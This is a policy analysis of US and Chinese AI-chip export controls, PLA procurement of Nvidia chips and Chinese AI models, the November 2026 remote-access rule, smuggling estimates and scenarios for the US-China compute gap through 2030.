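Beijing has been more explicit about the military value of chips when writing rules for foreigners. On 9 October 2025 it announced export controls on rare earths. Their uses in chipmaking include sputtering targets, which are blocks of material from which a machine deposits thin films on a wafer. Under *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a company outside China would need Beijing's permission to export certain magnets, sputtering targets and parts containing them if the listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value.

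The ministry said it would, in principle, refuse applications to supply foreign military users or uses that could improve "potential military capabilities". It would decide case by case on applications involving the production of logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller or memory chips with 256 or more layers, the machines and materials for producing those chips, or research on AI "with potential military uses".

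On paper, Beijing accepts much the same link between advanced chips, AI and military power as BIS did in 2022. But it seems to have borrowed much of the wording from BIS. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* calls the chip and AI terms almost identical to those in American controls. That is roughly true of the 14-nanometre limit, but the memory limits differ, as BIS had set its own at 128 layers. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2025) describes the approach as a systematic response to American rules. It notes that the ministry also refused subsidiaries in which a blacklisted company held at least 50 percent, a test BIS had adopted ten days earlier.

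The notice is better evidence that Beijing understood the American argument than that it wanted chips for the same purpose. A government can copy its rival's rule in retaliation without sharing the reasoning behind it. Chinese officials knew that American and Taiwanese companies needed rare earths to make advanced chips, so threatening that supply was a good way to pressure Washington, whatever they thought about military AI.

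The ministry also departed from the American model by naming no country, whereas BIS had planned to refuse most sales of AI chips to a whole country. The ministry proposed to refuse known military buyers and to review chipmakers and AI researchers individually. This assumes that officials can usually tell military from civilian uses, which BIS had said was impossible in China.

The rules on foreign-made goods never took effect. They were due to start on 1 December 2025, but Beijing suspended the notice on 7 November, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension of the October controls by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists Notice 61, with its clause on chips and AI,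 among the six notices covered.

Other controls remained in force. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), exporters have needed individual licences since April 2025 for seven rare earths, including two that are important for the magnets in electric cars and missiles. Beijing has also paused, until 27 January 2027, a 2024 ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and some other materials with both civilian and military uses. But a clause in the same 2024 notice that bans exports of these dual-use goods to American military users still applies, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Beijing thus kept its ban on supplying the American armed forces even while it suspended restrictions on the American chip industry for a few months at a time.

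## What PLA purchasing records show, published 2021 to 2026

Beijing's handling of the H200 is evidence of what civilian officials wanted. Evidence of what the military wants comes from the many tenders and contract awards that PLA units publish online. Since 2019, units in nearly every branch have sought Nvidia chips, often by name, and they continued to seek these chips after Washington banned their export to China. Most orders of known size are small. The PLA also uses AI models that Chinese companies trained on American chips, and these models may matter more than the chips it buys.

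Award notices name the winning supplier, so they are better evidence than tenders are that somebody expected to deliver, but even an award does not prove that a chip arrived. The most secret purchases are never published. Some published records conceal the buyer's name, which, according to The Wire China, generally means the buyer is a sensitive state organisation.

### The first counts

In 2021, CSET began using these records to study the PLA's AI purchases. A year later, CSET's *Silicon Twist* searched for AI chips in 66,000 purchase records that military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020. It found 24 contracts for a total of 97 chips, about four per contract and enough altogether to fill a dozen servers.

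American companies, including Nvidia, Intel and Xilinx, had designed nearly all of the 97 chips. Seven Chinese intermediaries sold them. None of the sellers was on an American blacklist, and probably none of the chips needed an export licence. CSET compared pursuing such suppliers one at a time to a game of whack-a-mole. It recommended controls based on the chips' technical characteristics, and BIS introduced such controls that October. But CSET had also warned that a nationwide embargo could backfire.

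### More than 540 requests by name

WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (June 2026) summarises the largest study of the PLA's demand for AI chips. The company analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 name a specific chip model. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17.

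These totals do not measure how often the PLA got round the controls. WireScreen says the 70 A800 records date from the year or so when Nvidia could legally sell that chip in China, and some of the A100 records must also predate the ban. The 58 H100 records are stronger evidence of evasion, because Washington restricted that chip before it went on sale. Some records may concern the same purchase, since PLA units advertised again when a tender failed.

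The Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare and electronic reconnaissance, bought more than any other branch, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). The National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2015, awarded the largest single contract, worth 396 million yuan (about $55 million), for a cluster of 474 servers. If each server held eight AI chips, the cluster would have nearly 3,800, almost twice as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. But it could have far fewer, because research clusters often include many servers with only ordinary processors.

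The controls made buying harder. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a Cyberspace Force research institute on the Entity List, failed to complete some purchases of American AI technology and had to readvertise them in another form. WireScreen's John Costello told the Times that the military took about a year to adapt, by lowering its requirements and finding new suppliers. Chinese military journals hardly mention a chip shortage, so these failed tenders are some of the best public evidence that certain units had one. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the defence technology university, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

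Costello said the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. That is too strong, because the records end with the contract and, as The Wire China points out, do not show whether restricted chips reached the PLA. Still, it would be strange for units to keep placing such orders for six years if suppliers never delivered. Military researchers also describe using the chips. In June 2025 the PLA Rocket Force's engineering university filed a patent for a system that detects targets in satellite or aerial images, and said it had trained the system on A100s. Reuters could not determine whether chips like these had entered China before the ban.

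### What the units wanted the chips for

Two CSET analysts, writing for the Emerging Technology Observatory in April 2026, reported finding hundreds of tenders for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. Some of the chips were under export controls and some were not. The tenders that describe a purpose fit the direct military uses BIS had warned about, although several of them did not require an especially powerful chip.

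In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for 16 H100s for work on electromagnetic and infrared characteristics. Aircraft and ships reflect radar waves and give off heat in patterns that sensors can recognise, so modelling these signatures helps a military identify enemy equipment and hide its own. The laboratory wanted to use the language models DeepSeek, in a 70-billion-parameter version, and Alibaba's Qwen, in a 32-billion-parameter version. Language models are poorly suited to calculating radar echoes directly, so the laboratory may have wanted them to write simulation code or interpret the results.

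**Simulation.** A July 2025 tender requested a server with H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". The CSET analysts think this could include modelling weapons, but the phrase could mean almost anything. A year earlier, another unit sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, roughly what 10,000 ordinary processor cores provide in six weeks. It required a supplier that could also provide V100s or A100s.

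**Cyber operations.** In January 2024 a cyber unit in Beijing sought four servers with A100s and required that they run hashcat, a program for guessing passwords. Gaming cards also do this well, so the unit either had other work in mind for the servers or asked for more than it needed. In 2023 another cyber unit bought A100s and A800s together with network security equipment from Cisco, Fortinet and other American companies. WireScreen thinks the unit was building a range for practising attacks, which is plausible because many foreign networks use the same equipment.

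In *China's Military AI Wish List*, the broadest survey of what the PLA wants AI to do, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used keywords and a language model to collect more than 9,000 AI-related tenders from 2023 and 2024. They then read a large share of the relevant ones themselves. Their definition of "AI-related" includes robots, virtual reality and data collection, so most of the tenders are not requests for chips.

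The PLA wanted software to combine readings from satellites, drones and sonar, mainly to find ships and submarines. It also wanted command systems that would predict political events from news and social media, and another that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. One unit asked for a library of material for making deepfakes, drawn from sources in at least ten languages.

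Most of these projects had small budgets, and suppliers often had only three to six months to finish. None of the tenders was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA was trying many things cheaply to see what worked, but they do not know how much did. Outsiders would struggle to check their interpretation, because the tenders are no longer online and the researchers withheld the references.

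Much of this software needs little computing power. A camera that reads licence plates at the gate of a base, for example, can run on a small processor. The ocean projects need more, because a model of normal underwater sound and temperature requires so much data that some units put in separate requests for storage and computing. Like the military journals, the tenders are mostly about gathering and combining data.

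### Universities and rented chips

Chinese universities with defence ties are easier to study than the PLA because they publish more of their purchases. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation, found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. It counted only chips named in the documents, so the true number is almost certainly higher.

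Buyers often state civilian purposes. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* includes four A100s for a communications platform at a state telecommunications institute and networking equipment for medical AI at a Peking University hospital. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s to help operate a container terminal remotely, but had not yet awarded the contract. C4ADS stresses that most buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. But the state runs nearly all of China's leading universities, so a government tie alone is weak evidence of military use.

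Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an is a stronger case. It researches military aircraft and missiles, and has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it paid 874,700 yuan for two H200s, though the chips were for its management school (Baptista, 2026, *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*).

The university's rental contracts are more informative. In January its cybersecurity school signed two contracts to rent servers for adapting AI models to its own purposes. Each contract covered one server with eight H200s for seven months and cost about 441,000 yuan, roughly the price of buying one H200. In April another of the university's institutes rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow, which is useful for designing bridges as well as aircraft and missiles.

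The PLA rents chips as well. WireScreen found that the Joint Logistics Support Force, which runs military supply and hospitals, had awarded a commercial computing company a 20-million-yuan contract for time on AI chips. The university's H200s cost about 11 yuan per chip per hour. At that price, the contract would pay for around 200 chips running continuously for a year, or for more chips if they were older models. The chips stay in a commercial data centre in China, so export officials have no shipment to stop when the military starts using them.

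Other purchases are tiny. In June 2026 the national supercomputing centre in Jinan, on the Entity List since 2021, spent 148,500 yuan (about $22,000) on Nvidia graphics cards and desktop AI computers, according to Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026). The notice did not specify whether the cards were the standard version, which needs a licence, or the weaker one Nvidia made for China. Tsinghua University in Beijing bought on a larger scale. WireScreen (2026) identified 54 procurements of advanced AI equipment by the university over seven months, but did not conclude that suppliers had delivered any of it.

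### DeepSeek in uniform

PLA units can download many Chinese AI models for free and run them on whatever chips they have. They began seeking to use them widely in 2025. By that October, Reuters had seen a dozen tenders from PLA organisations that involved DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens over six months, on a website that posts about 25,000 notices a day.

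The requests range from office work to tasks much closer to combat. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Under other tenders, DeepSeek would help direct groups of unmanned vehicles and support "psychological attack" and propaganda. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a closed training network, on which DeepSeek and other large models would provide "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

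The PLA has also shown interest in models other than DeepSeek. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese AI models. It cites an October 2024 notice for Zhipu's GLM models to run on a military office network, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). In January 2026 the military also sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen. PLA units had explored Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models for writing software on isolated networks, and AI for drafting medical records, according to the summary in *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026).

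The committees also reported that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. They had "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed, and the visits could have had other purposes. The investigation cited no case of the PLA using DeepSeek in a real cyberattack or other operation.

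PLA researchers disagree about these models. Those at the defence technology university praise DeepSeek for needing less computing power, while specialists at the army's artillery and air defence academy have warned that it can produce unstable results, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this.

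American chips made most of these models possible. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800s, and Epoch AI research cited by The Wire China found that over 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The CSET analysts conclude that slowing China's commercial laboratories will eventually slow the PLA too.

The argument has limits, however, because Washington cannot take back a model that anyone can download, and a unit that wants to translate documents or fill in medical records may do well enough with last year's model. A delay at the most advanced laboratories would therefore matter mainly for harder tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software.

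Not every model in the tenders depends on chips sold to China. The 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in the signature-modelling tender was most likely a version of Llama that DeepSeek had retrained on R1's answers. The American company Meta trained and released Llama, so no restriction on chips for China would have kept it from the PLA. Bresnick also notes that Zhipu recently released a model trained on Chinese chips. If more laboratories manage that, American controls will have less influence over the models available to the PLA.

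### Who sells AI to the PLA

Contract awards also provide a rough test of military-civil fusion. In September 2025, CSET published a study of 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, which named 1,560 different winners. Of the 338 that had won at least two contracts, close to three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies, two-thirds of which were founded after 2010, won 764 contracts in total, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions in the sample.

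Eleven of the 15 organisations that won the most contracts were still state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties, and China Electronics Technology Group was among the leaders. The newer companies averaged about three contracts each. CSET relied on companies' own reports of their ownership, so some may have had state investors they did not disclose.

The PLA can evidently buy AI from ordinary technology companies, as military-civil fusion was meant to allow. CSET is unsure whether the policy is the reason, since private companies may simply want the business. The vast majority of these companies and institutions were not under American sanctions. This makes export controls difficult in practice, because a seller that checks its customers against a blacklist will miss most of the companies that supply AI to the PLA. The award notices support BIS's 2022 argument that officials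 could not reliably separate military buyers from civilian ones.

### Are the quantities trivial?

Nvidia disputes the importance of these purchases. A spokesperson told The Wire China that it was "silly" and "untrue" to suggest that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". Another spokesman, John Rizzo, told the Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, and that China has enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare". He had earlier told Reuters that restricted products would be useless for military purposes without support, software or maintenance.

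The PLA has almost certainly sought more than "a few dozen" chips. If each of WireScreen's 540 records were for four chips, the average in 2020, the total would be more than 2,000, not counting anything secret. Removing duplicates would lower that figure, and the 474-server cluster could raise it a great deal. Even so, a few thousand chips spread over several years and many units are far fewer than 100,000 in one place.

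How much that matters depends on what the PLA does with the chips. The 16 H100s that the research laboratory wanted have 80 gigabytes of memory each. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, so it fits on two H100s with a little memory left for the text it is processing, and 16 can run eight copies at once.

Retraining such a model on new data also takes about sixteen H100s. The usual method stores several extra numbers for each parameter while adjusting it, so it needs around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes in total. Other methods change only a small fraction of the parameters and need fewer chips. Training the same model from scratch takes far more computing.

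| Task with a 70-billion-parameter model | Memory needed | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run one copy | 140 GB | 2 |
| Adjust every parameter on a billion tokens of new text | About 1,120 GB | 16, for less than a day |
| Train it from nothing on 15 trillion tokens | Spread over thousands of chips | 10,000 for 18 days (16 would take about 31 years) |

The full-sized DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek released it in a form that uses about one byte per parameter, so it takes up about 671 gigabytes. One server with eight H20s has 768 gigabytes of memory, so a unit that acquired a single such server could run what was, in early 2025, China's best model.

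Developing a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips or more. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 used only 2,048, but the company also needed chips for experiments and for serving customers. House investigators said in April 2025 that it used "tens of thousands" (The Washington Times, 2025). Rizzo compares the PLA's known purchases with what this work requires, and he is right that they could not support it. But the PLA has little reason to develop a leading model when it can download one that a civilian company has already developed.

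Rizzo's claim about domestic chips is also partly right. Huawei makes many times more chips than it would need to fill orders like those in the tenders. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) made the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei would produce two million in 2026, and Bresnick's figure for the newest models is 750,000. But China does not have "millions to spare". Feith cites an estimate that Huawei's entire 2026 output would equal 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s, a chip much faster than the H200, and Chinese technology companies want far more than that. The PLA would probably get what it needed only because the state could give its orders priority.

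The argument about support and software is weaker. Many of the tenders came from research institutes whose engineers can maintain a server themselves, and someone else maintains rented chips. Software is in fact a likely reason units still ask for Nvidia, because researchers have written much of their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and adapting it to Huawei's chips can take months.

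The tenders contradict Huang's prediction that the PLA would avoid American chips because it could not rely on them. A unit that wants 16 H100s to run a model for a year or two can accept some risk of losing supplies later, because the chips it already has will keep working. That risk is a better reason not to build a whole weapons programme around a foreign product.

### The move towards Huawei

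Many tenders in CSET's collection require domestic technology. Rizzo told the Times that PLA units had also asked specifically for Huawei's chips. Reuters found demand for these chips in procurement notices and patents from PLA affiliates.

Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company, won one of the largest PLA contracts for DeepSeek tools, according to Jamestown. It builds its computers mainly around Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips, and advertises its core components as domestic. The company has sold AI hardware worth tens of millions of yuan to the PLA and defence firms. Sunny Cheung of Jamestown, who analysed several hundred tenders from six months of 2025, told Reuters that the PLA was increasingly using contractors that claimed to use only domestic hardware. Reuters could not confirm this.

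DeepSeek made the change easier. PLA researchers wrote that its models needed so much less computing power that they could run on less advanced Huawei chips, and presented this as a way to reduce dependence on Western supply chains. They considered secure supply as well as battlefield performance. Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that most of the PLA's tenders for DeepSeek involve running finished models, which Chinese chips do well.

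Patent applications suggest that the move towards Huawei chips was still limited by late 2025. Over two years, researchers at the defence technology university and seven other universities with close defence ties filed 35 applications that mentioned the A100 and 15 on AI that mentioned Huawei's Ascend. Patents often describe work done a year or more earlier on equipment that was already old, so these figures probably understate how far new purchases had moved towards Huawei. They also cover universities, not combat units.

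WireScreen found that military units often wanted Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so that the order looked like a domestic purchase. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, describes this as a frequent disguise. In its notice, the Jinan supercomputing centre likewise listed a Chinese brand name for its Nvidia products.

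The units that did this technically complied with a policy meant to secure China's supply, while still getting the chips they preferred. Their superiors may have known and considered it a sensible compromise until Huawei's products improved. Either way, in the PLA as in the civilian economy, officials press for Chinese chips while the people who have to use them often want Nvidia's.

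## The remote-access rule and the export-control argument, November and December 2026

Chinese companies that could not import enough Nvidia chips could legally rent them in other countries, and by mid-2026 Chinese developers were training their most advanced models largely this way. On 19 November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for most rentals large enough to train such models. Supporters and opponents of the rule often disagree about what China wants the chips for.

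### What the rule requires

For years BIS did not count renting out computing power as an export. It said so in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and again in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Shanghai company barred from importing an H100 could therefore lawfully rent time on one in Malaysia.

The new rule mostly avoids that legal problem by controlling the chips rather than their rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone exporting or transferring advanced AI chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The data centre can be anywhere. An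 operator that takes on large Chinese customers after buying its chips also needs a licence. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The main threat to them is being unable to buy more chips.

A volume is significant if the chips serving these customers have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or about 2,400 of the older A100s. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 have a combined TPP of about 32 million, so a foreign data centre renting out that cluster today would need a licence.

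The limit is a serious obstacle to training large models but much less of one to using them. At the practical speed assumed earlier, 760 H100s would take about eight months to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, about 16 times as large, would take more than ten years. But the same chips could run 380 copies of the finished smaller model at once.

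Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a cluster among several buildings, because data centres networked to work as a unit count as one. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Chips split up this way would be poor for training a large model but would work well for running finished ones. This may be one reason the chip research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories could move their training to China and run their models abroad, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

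Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that someone will pass them on. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says American-owned companies are exempt if they file monthly reports. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

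The rule also tightens checks on chip factories. A factory that makes an advanced processor for an outside designer has to presume that the processor is a controlled AI chip unless there is good evidence that it isn't. BIS has removed some of the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer comes from a country to which AI chips can't be exported without a licence. This will make it harder for Chinese designers to get AI chips made in Taiwan, where some of Huawei's may have been made.

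### The official reasons

BIS justifies the rule by saying that advanced models could help develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, and support cyber-espionage, sabotage of computer networks and disinformation. In 2022 its evidence was mostly about supercomputers in weapons laboratories. Its examples are still military, but the reasoning is now closer to the argument for a general lead in AI.

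The threshold fits that reading. The PLA laboratory that sought 16 H100s in 2025 wanted about one fiftieth of what a foreign data centre may now supply to Chinese companies without this licence. To target mainly direct military use, BIS would have needed a far lower limit, at least for customers with military ties, although it also has separate restrictions on listed organisations.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which video or product to show next, because they "do not pose the same national security threat". These systems are central to the businesses of ByteDance and Alibaba. A government trying to hold back the Chinese economy in general would be very unlikely to exempt them, so the exemption is evidence against the claim that the military argument is a pretext. But the rule still restricts Chinese companies that want to train language models for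 purely commercial reasons.

The rule fits awkwardly with the January decision by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) to consider sales to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, including the H200. BIS later approved licences for nearly 880,000 chips. The administration was therefore willing to let Tencent own H200s in China, yet within a year it required a Malaysian company to get a licence to rent Tencent a thousand of them. BIS will also consider remote-access applications case by case, so the rule could be almost a ban or little more than paperwork.

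### Megaspeed and the split in Washington

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 paper from the research firm Rhodium Group, summarises reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry into the company after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). According to the reports, the department also delayed adding Megaspeed to the Entity List for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it to act.

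The reports came out in November, after leaks about a relationship between Jensen Huang and a Megaspeed executive led to Huang's resignation. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. The same day, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on the Entity List.

Officials were already working on remote access before the scandal. In August, after the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, they were studying how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the remote-access rule the first policy response to the scandal, but the scandal probably affected the rule's timing and authorship more than its content. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had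 written the rule, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

The dispute between departments makes American motives harder for Beijing to interpret. Within a year, Washington licensed the H200 for sale to China and then restricted rental of the same chip elsewhere. The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. A Chinese planner worried about secure supply could reasonably conclude that access to American chips depends on which officials have the most influence in Washington at the time.

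### How many chips got through

SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That would be roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million chips if each accounts for 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The firm sells data on the chip trade, so it benefits from interest in the subject, but *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) supports the estimate with public trade statistics.

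China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending. Some of that gap has legitimate causes. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence. But the servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia are worth an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers and about right for a server full of AI chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate that this trade is worth at least $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips.

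The trade figures make it hard to argue that smuggling is trivial, though they cannot identify the final users or show that every shipment was illegal. Huang conceded at the Senate hearing of 3 December that smuggling happens. Senators who want stricter controls could take this as proof that enforcement has failed. It also weakens the argument that licensed sales are needed to keep Chinese users supplied with American chips, since many chips reached China without licences.

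The rule affected business almost immediately. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and some data centre operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. By early December SemiAnalysis was tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or operators had delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

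The rule leaves a large gap inside the United States. Chinese companies can legally build data centres there and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out, and a rule on exports does not obviously apply to chips that never leave the country. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and a Senate version was still pending in December. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* predicts that carrying out the act would require cloud companies to check their customers' identities much as banks do. The act would also give BIS firmer legal authority, since the November rule depends partly on contestable claims about what earlier regulations already prohibited.

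### What each side assumes about China

Supporters of strict denial usually assume that a general lead in AI will be decisive. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes strategic planners who think that the first country to reach AGI will begin a "hundred-year dynasty". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, argues less dramatically that the country with the most compute can train better models, use them more widely and run more of the experiments that lead to better methods, so its lead reinforces itself. Feith also expects compute to be the decisive factor, and told the Senate that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's.

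These arguments do not require Chinese leaders to want AGI. If AGI would give its owner lasting dominance, the United States would have to worry about any Chinese laboratory that might build it, whatever Xi intended. Evidence that Beijing cares more about factories than AGI therefore doesn't refute the case for denying China AI chips, though it makes the danger less immediate.

According to Rhodium Group, the American AI company Anthropic adds a safety argument for strict controls. If AI that builds its own successors is dangerous enough for American laboratories to slow down, they can do so only if Chinese laboratories slow down too, which strict controls would help ensure. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls because they would hinder its Chinese competitors, just as Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips.

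Nvidia and its allies see self-improving AI as a normal step in the technology's development. They argue that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones. They assume that Chinese companies want the best chips and that Beijing will let them buy as many as they like. The companies' orders support the first assumption, but Beijing's treatment of the H20 and H200 contradicts the second.

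The case for dependence was stronger for rented chips. Beijing rationed H200 imports but seems to have tolerated companies training models in Malaysia or Singapore. Perhaps officials thought renting chips abroad hurt Huawei less than importing servers, or perhaps they had no easy way to stop it. Either way, some of China's best laboratories had come to rely on chips that Washington could influence. Washington is using that influence through the November rule, which gives the laboratories a strong reason not to rely on such chips again.

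The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reports the common objection that, through conditional sales, American companies might be financing the Chinese AI that later replaces them. This would be a serious problem if the sales mainly helped China get by until its own chips were good enough. Beijing's rationing suggests that it wanted to use the sales roughly that way.

The Chinese government calls the controls economic coercion. It presents Chinese demand for the chips as a matter of development and does not mention that PLA units were seeking the same ones. Chinese officials have a stronger case when they say that Washington keeps expanding its idea of national security. In 2015 the US government was refusing processors to four supercomputing organisations, and by late 2026 it was regulating how many chips a Brazilian data centre could rent to a Chinese firm.

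### Does denial create the rivalry?

In a security dilemma, a state takes steps to protect itself that make a rival feel less safe. The rival responds in kind, and both end up worse off even though neither wanted a conflict. The worry with chips is that Washington withholds them because it fears Chinese military AI, Beijing builds its own chip industry because it fears being cut off, and each treats the other's precaution as proof of hostile plans.

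The severity of such a dilemma depends partly on whether the two sides can tell defensive measures from offensive ones, which is difficult with AI chips. A Huawei factory built to protect China from an embargo can also supply missile designers, and an American rule meant to hold back those designers also applies to hospitals.

The history supports part of this account. China was already worried about supply before the American restrictions, but they repeatedly gave it new reasons to worry. Beijing responded with export controls of its own in the rare-earth rules of October 2025.

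The account does not explain the PLA's interest in AI nearly as well. Xi told the armed forces to speed up intelligentization in 2017, five years before Washington restricted AI chip exports to the whole of China, and PLA writers wanted to use AI to find targets and overtake the American military. Beijing also claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. American fears about Chinese military AI therefore have some basis, and friendlier policies alone would not remove them.

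The dilemma may be most dangerous where Chinese views are still forming. Most of the evidence suggests that Chinese leaders do not yet see AGI as a race with one winner, but they may come to if Washington keeps acting as though it is one. The wording of the November rule could encourage that view. Under Trump's order on terminology, BIS replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout, so the rule is written to stop Chinese companies from training "advanced SI models". American officials may regard this as a change of label, but Chinese officials could take it literally.

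Loosening the controls might not reverse the process, because the next administration could break any promise to keep selling chips. A narrower policy might still reassure Beijing about AGI, even if Beijing remained worried about its chip supply.

### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group has estimated how far American policy could change the balance of compute by 2030. It compares all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent elsewhere.

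In its first scenario, Trump makes a deal with China. Chinese companies may rent American chips remotely, but only through large American cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Each scenario has two versions, depending on how well China expands its own chip production.

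| Scenario | US-China compute gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement makes the 2030 gap more than three times as large if Chinese factories do badly, but less than twice as large if they do well. By then, China's success in making chips matters at least as much as American policy.

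The figures measure quantities of compute, not how good each country's AI is. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a laboratory with a fifth of its rival's compute could match the rival's result about a year and a half later, and one with a seventeenth about two and a half years later. On that assumption, strict enforcement would add roughly a year to the American lead if Chinese factories struggled, and about six months if they did well. The real delay could be shorter, because Chinese laboratories can learn from American ones, or longer, if a laboratory with more compute also finds better methods first.

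Both scenarios require Washington to close the existing ways around its export controls. A bargain with American cloud companies is of little use to Washington if Chinese customers can get smuggled chips and use them unmonitored. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy between the two, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and advisers with opposing views keep gaining and losing influence. Beijing would continue to pursue self-reliance.

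### What each Chinese motive would imply for policy

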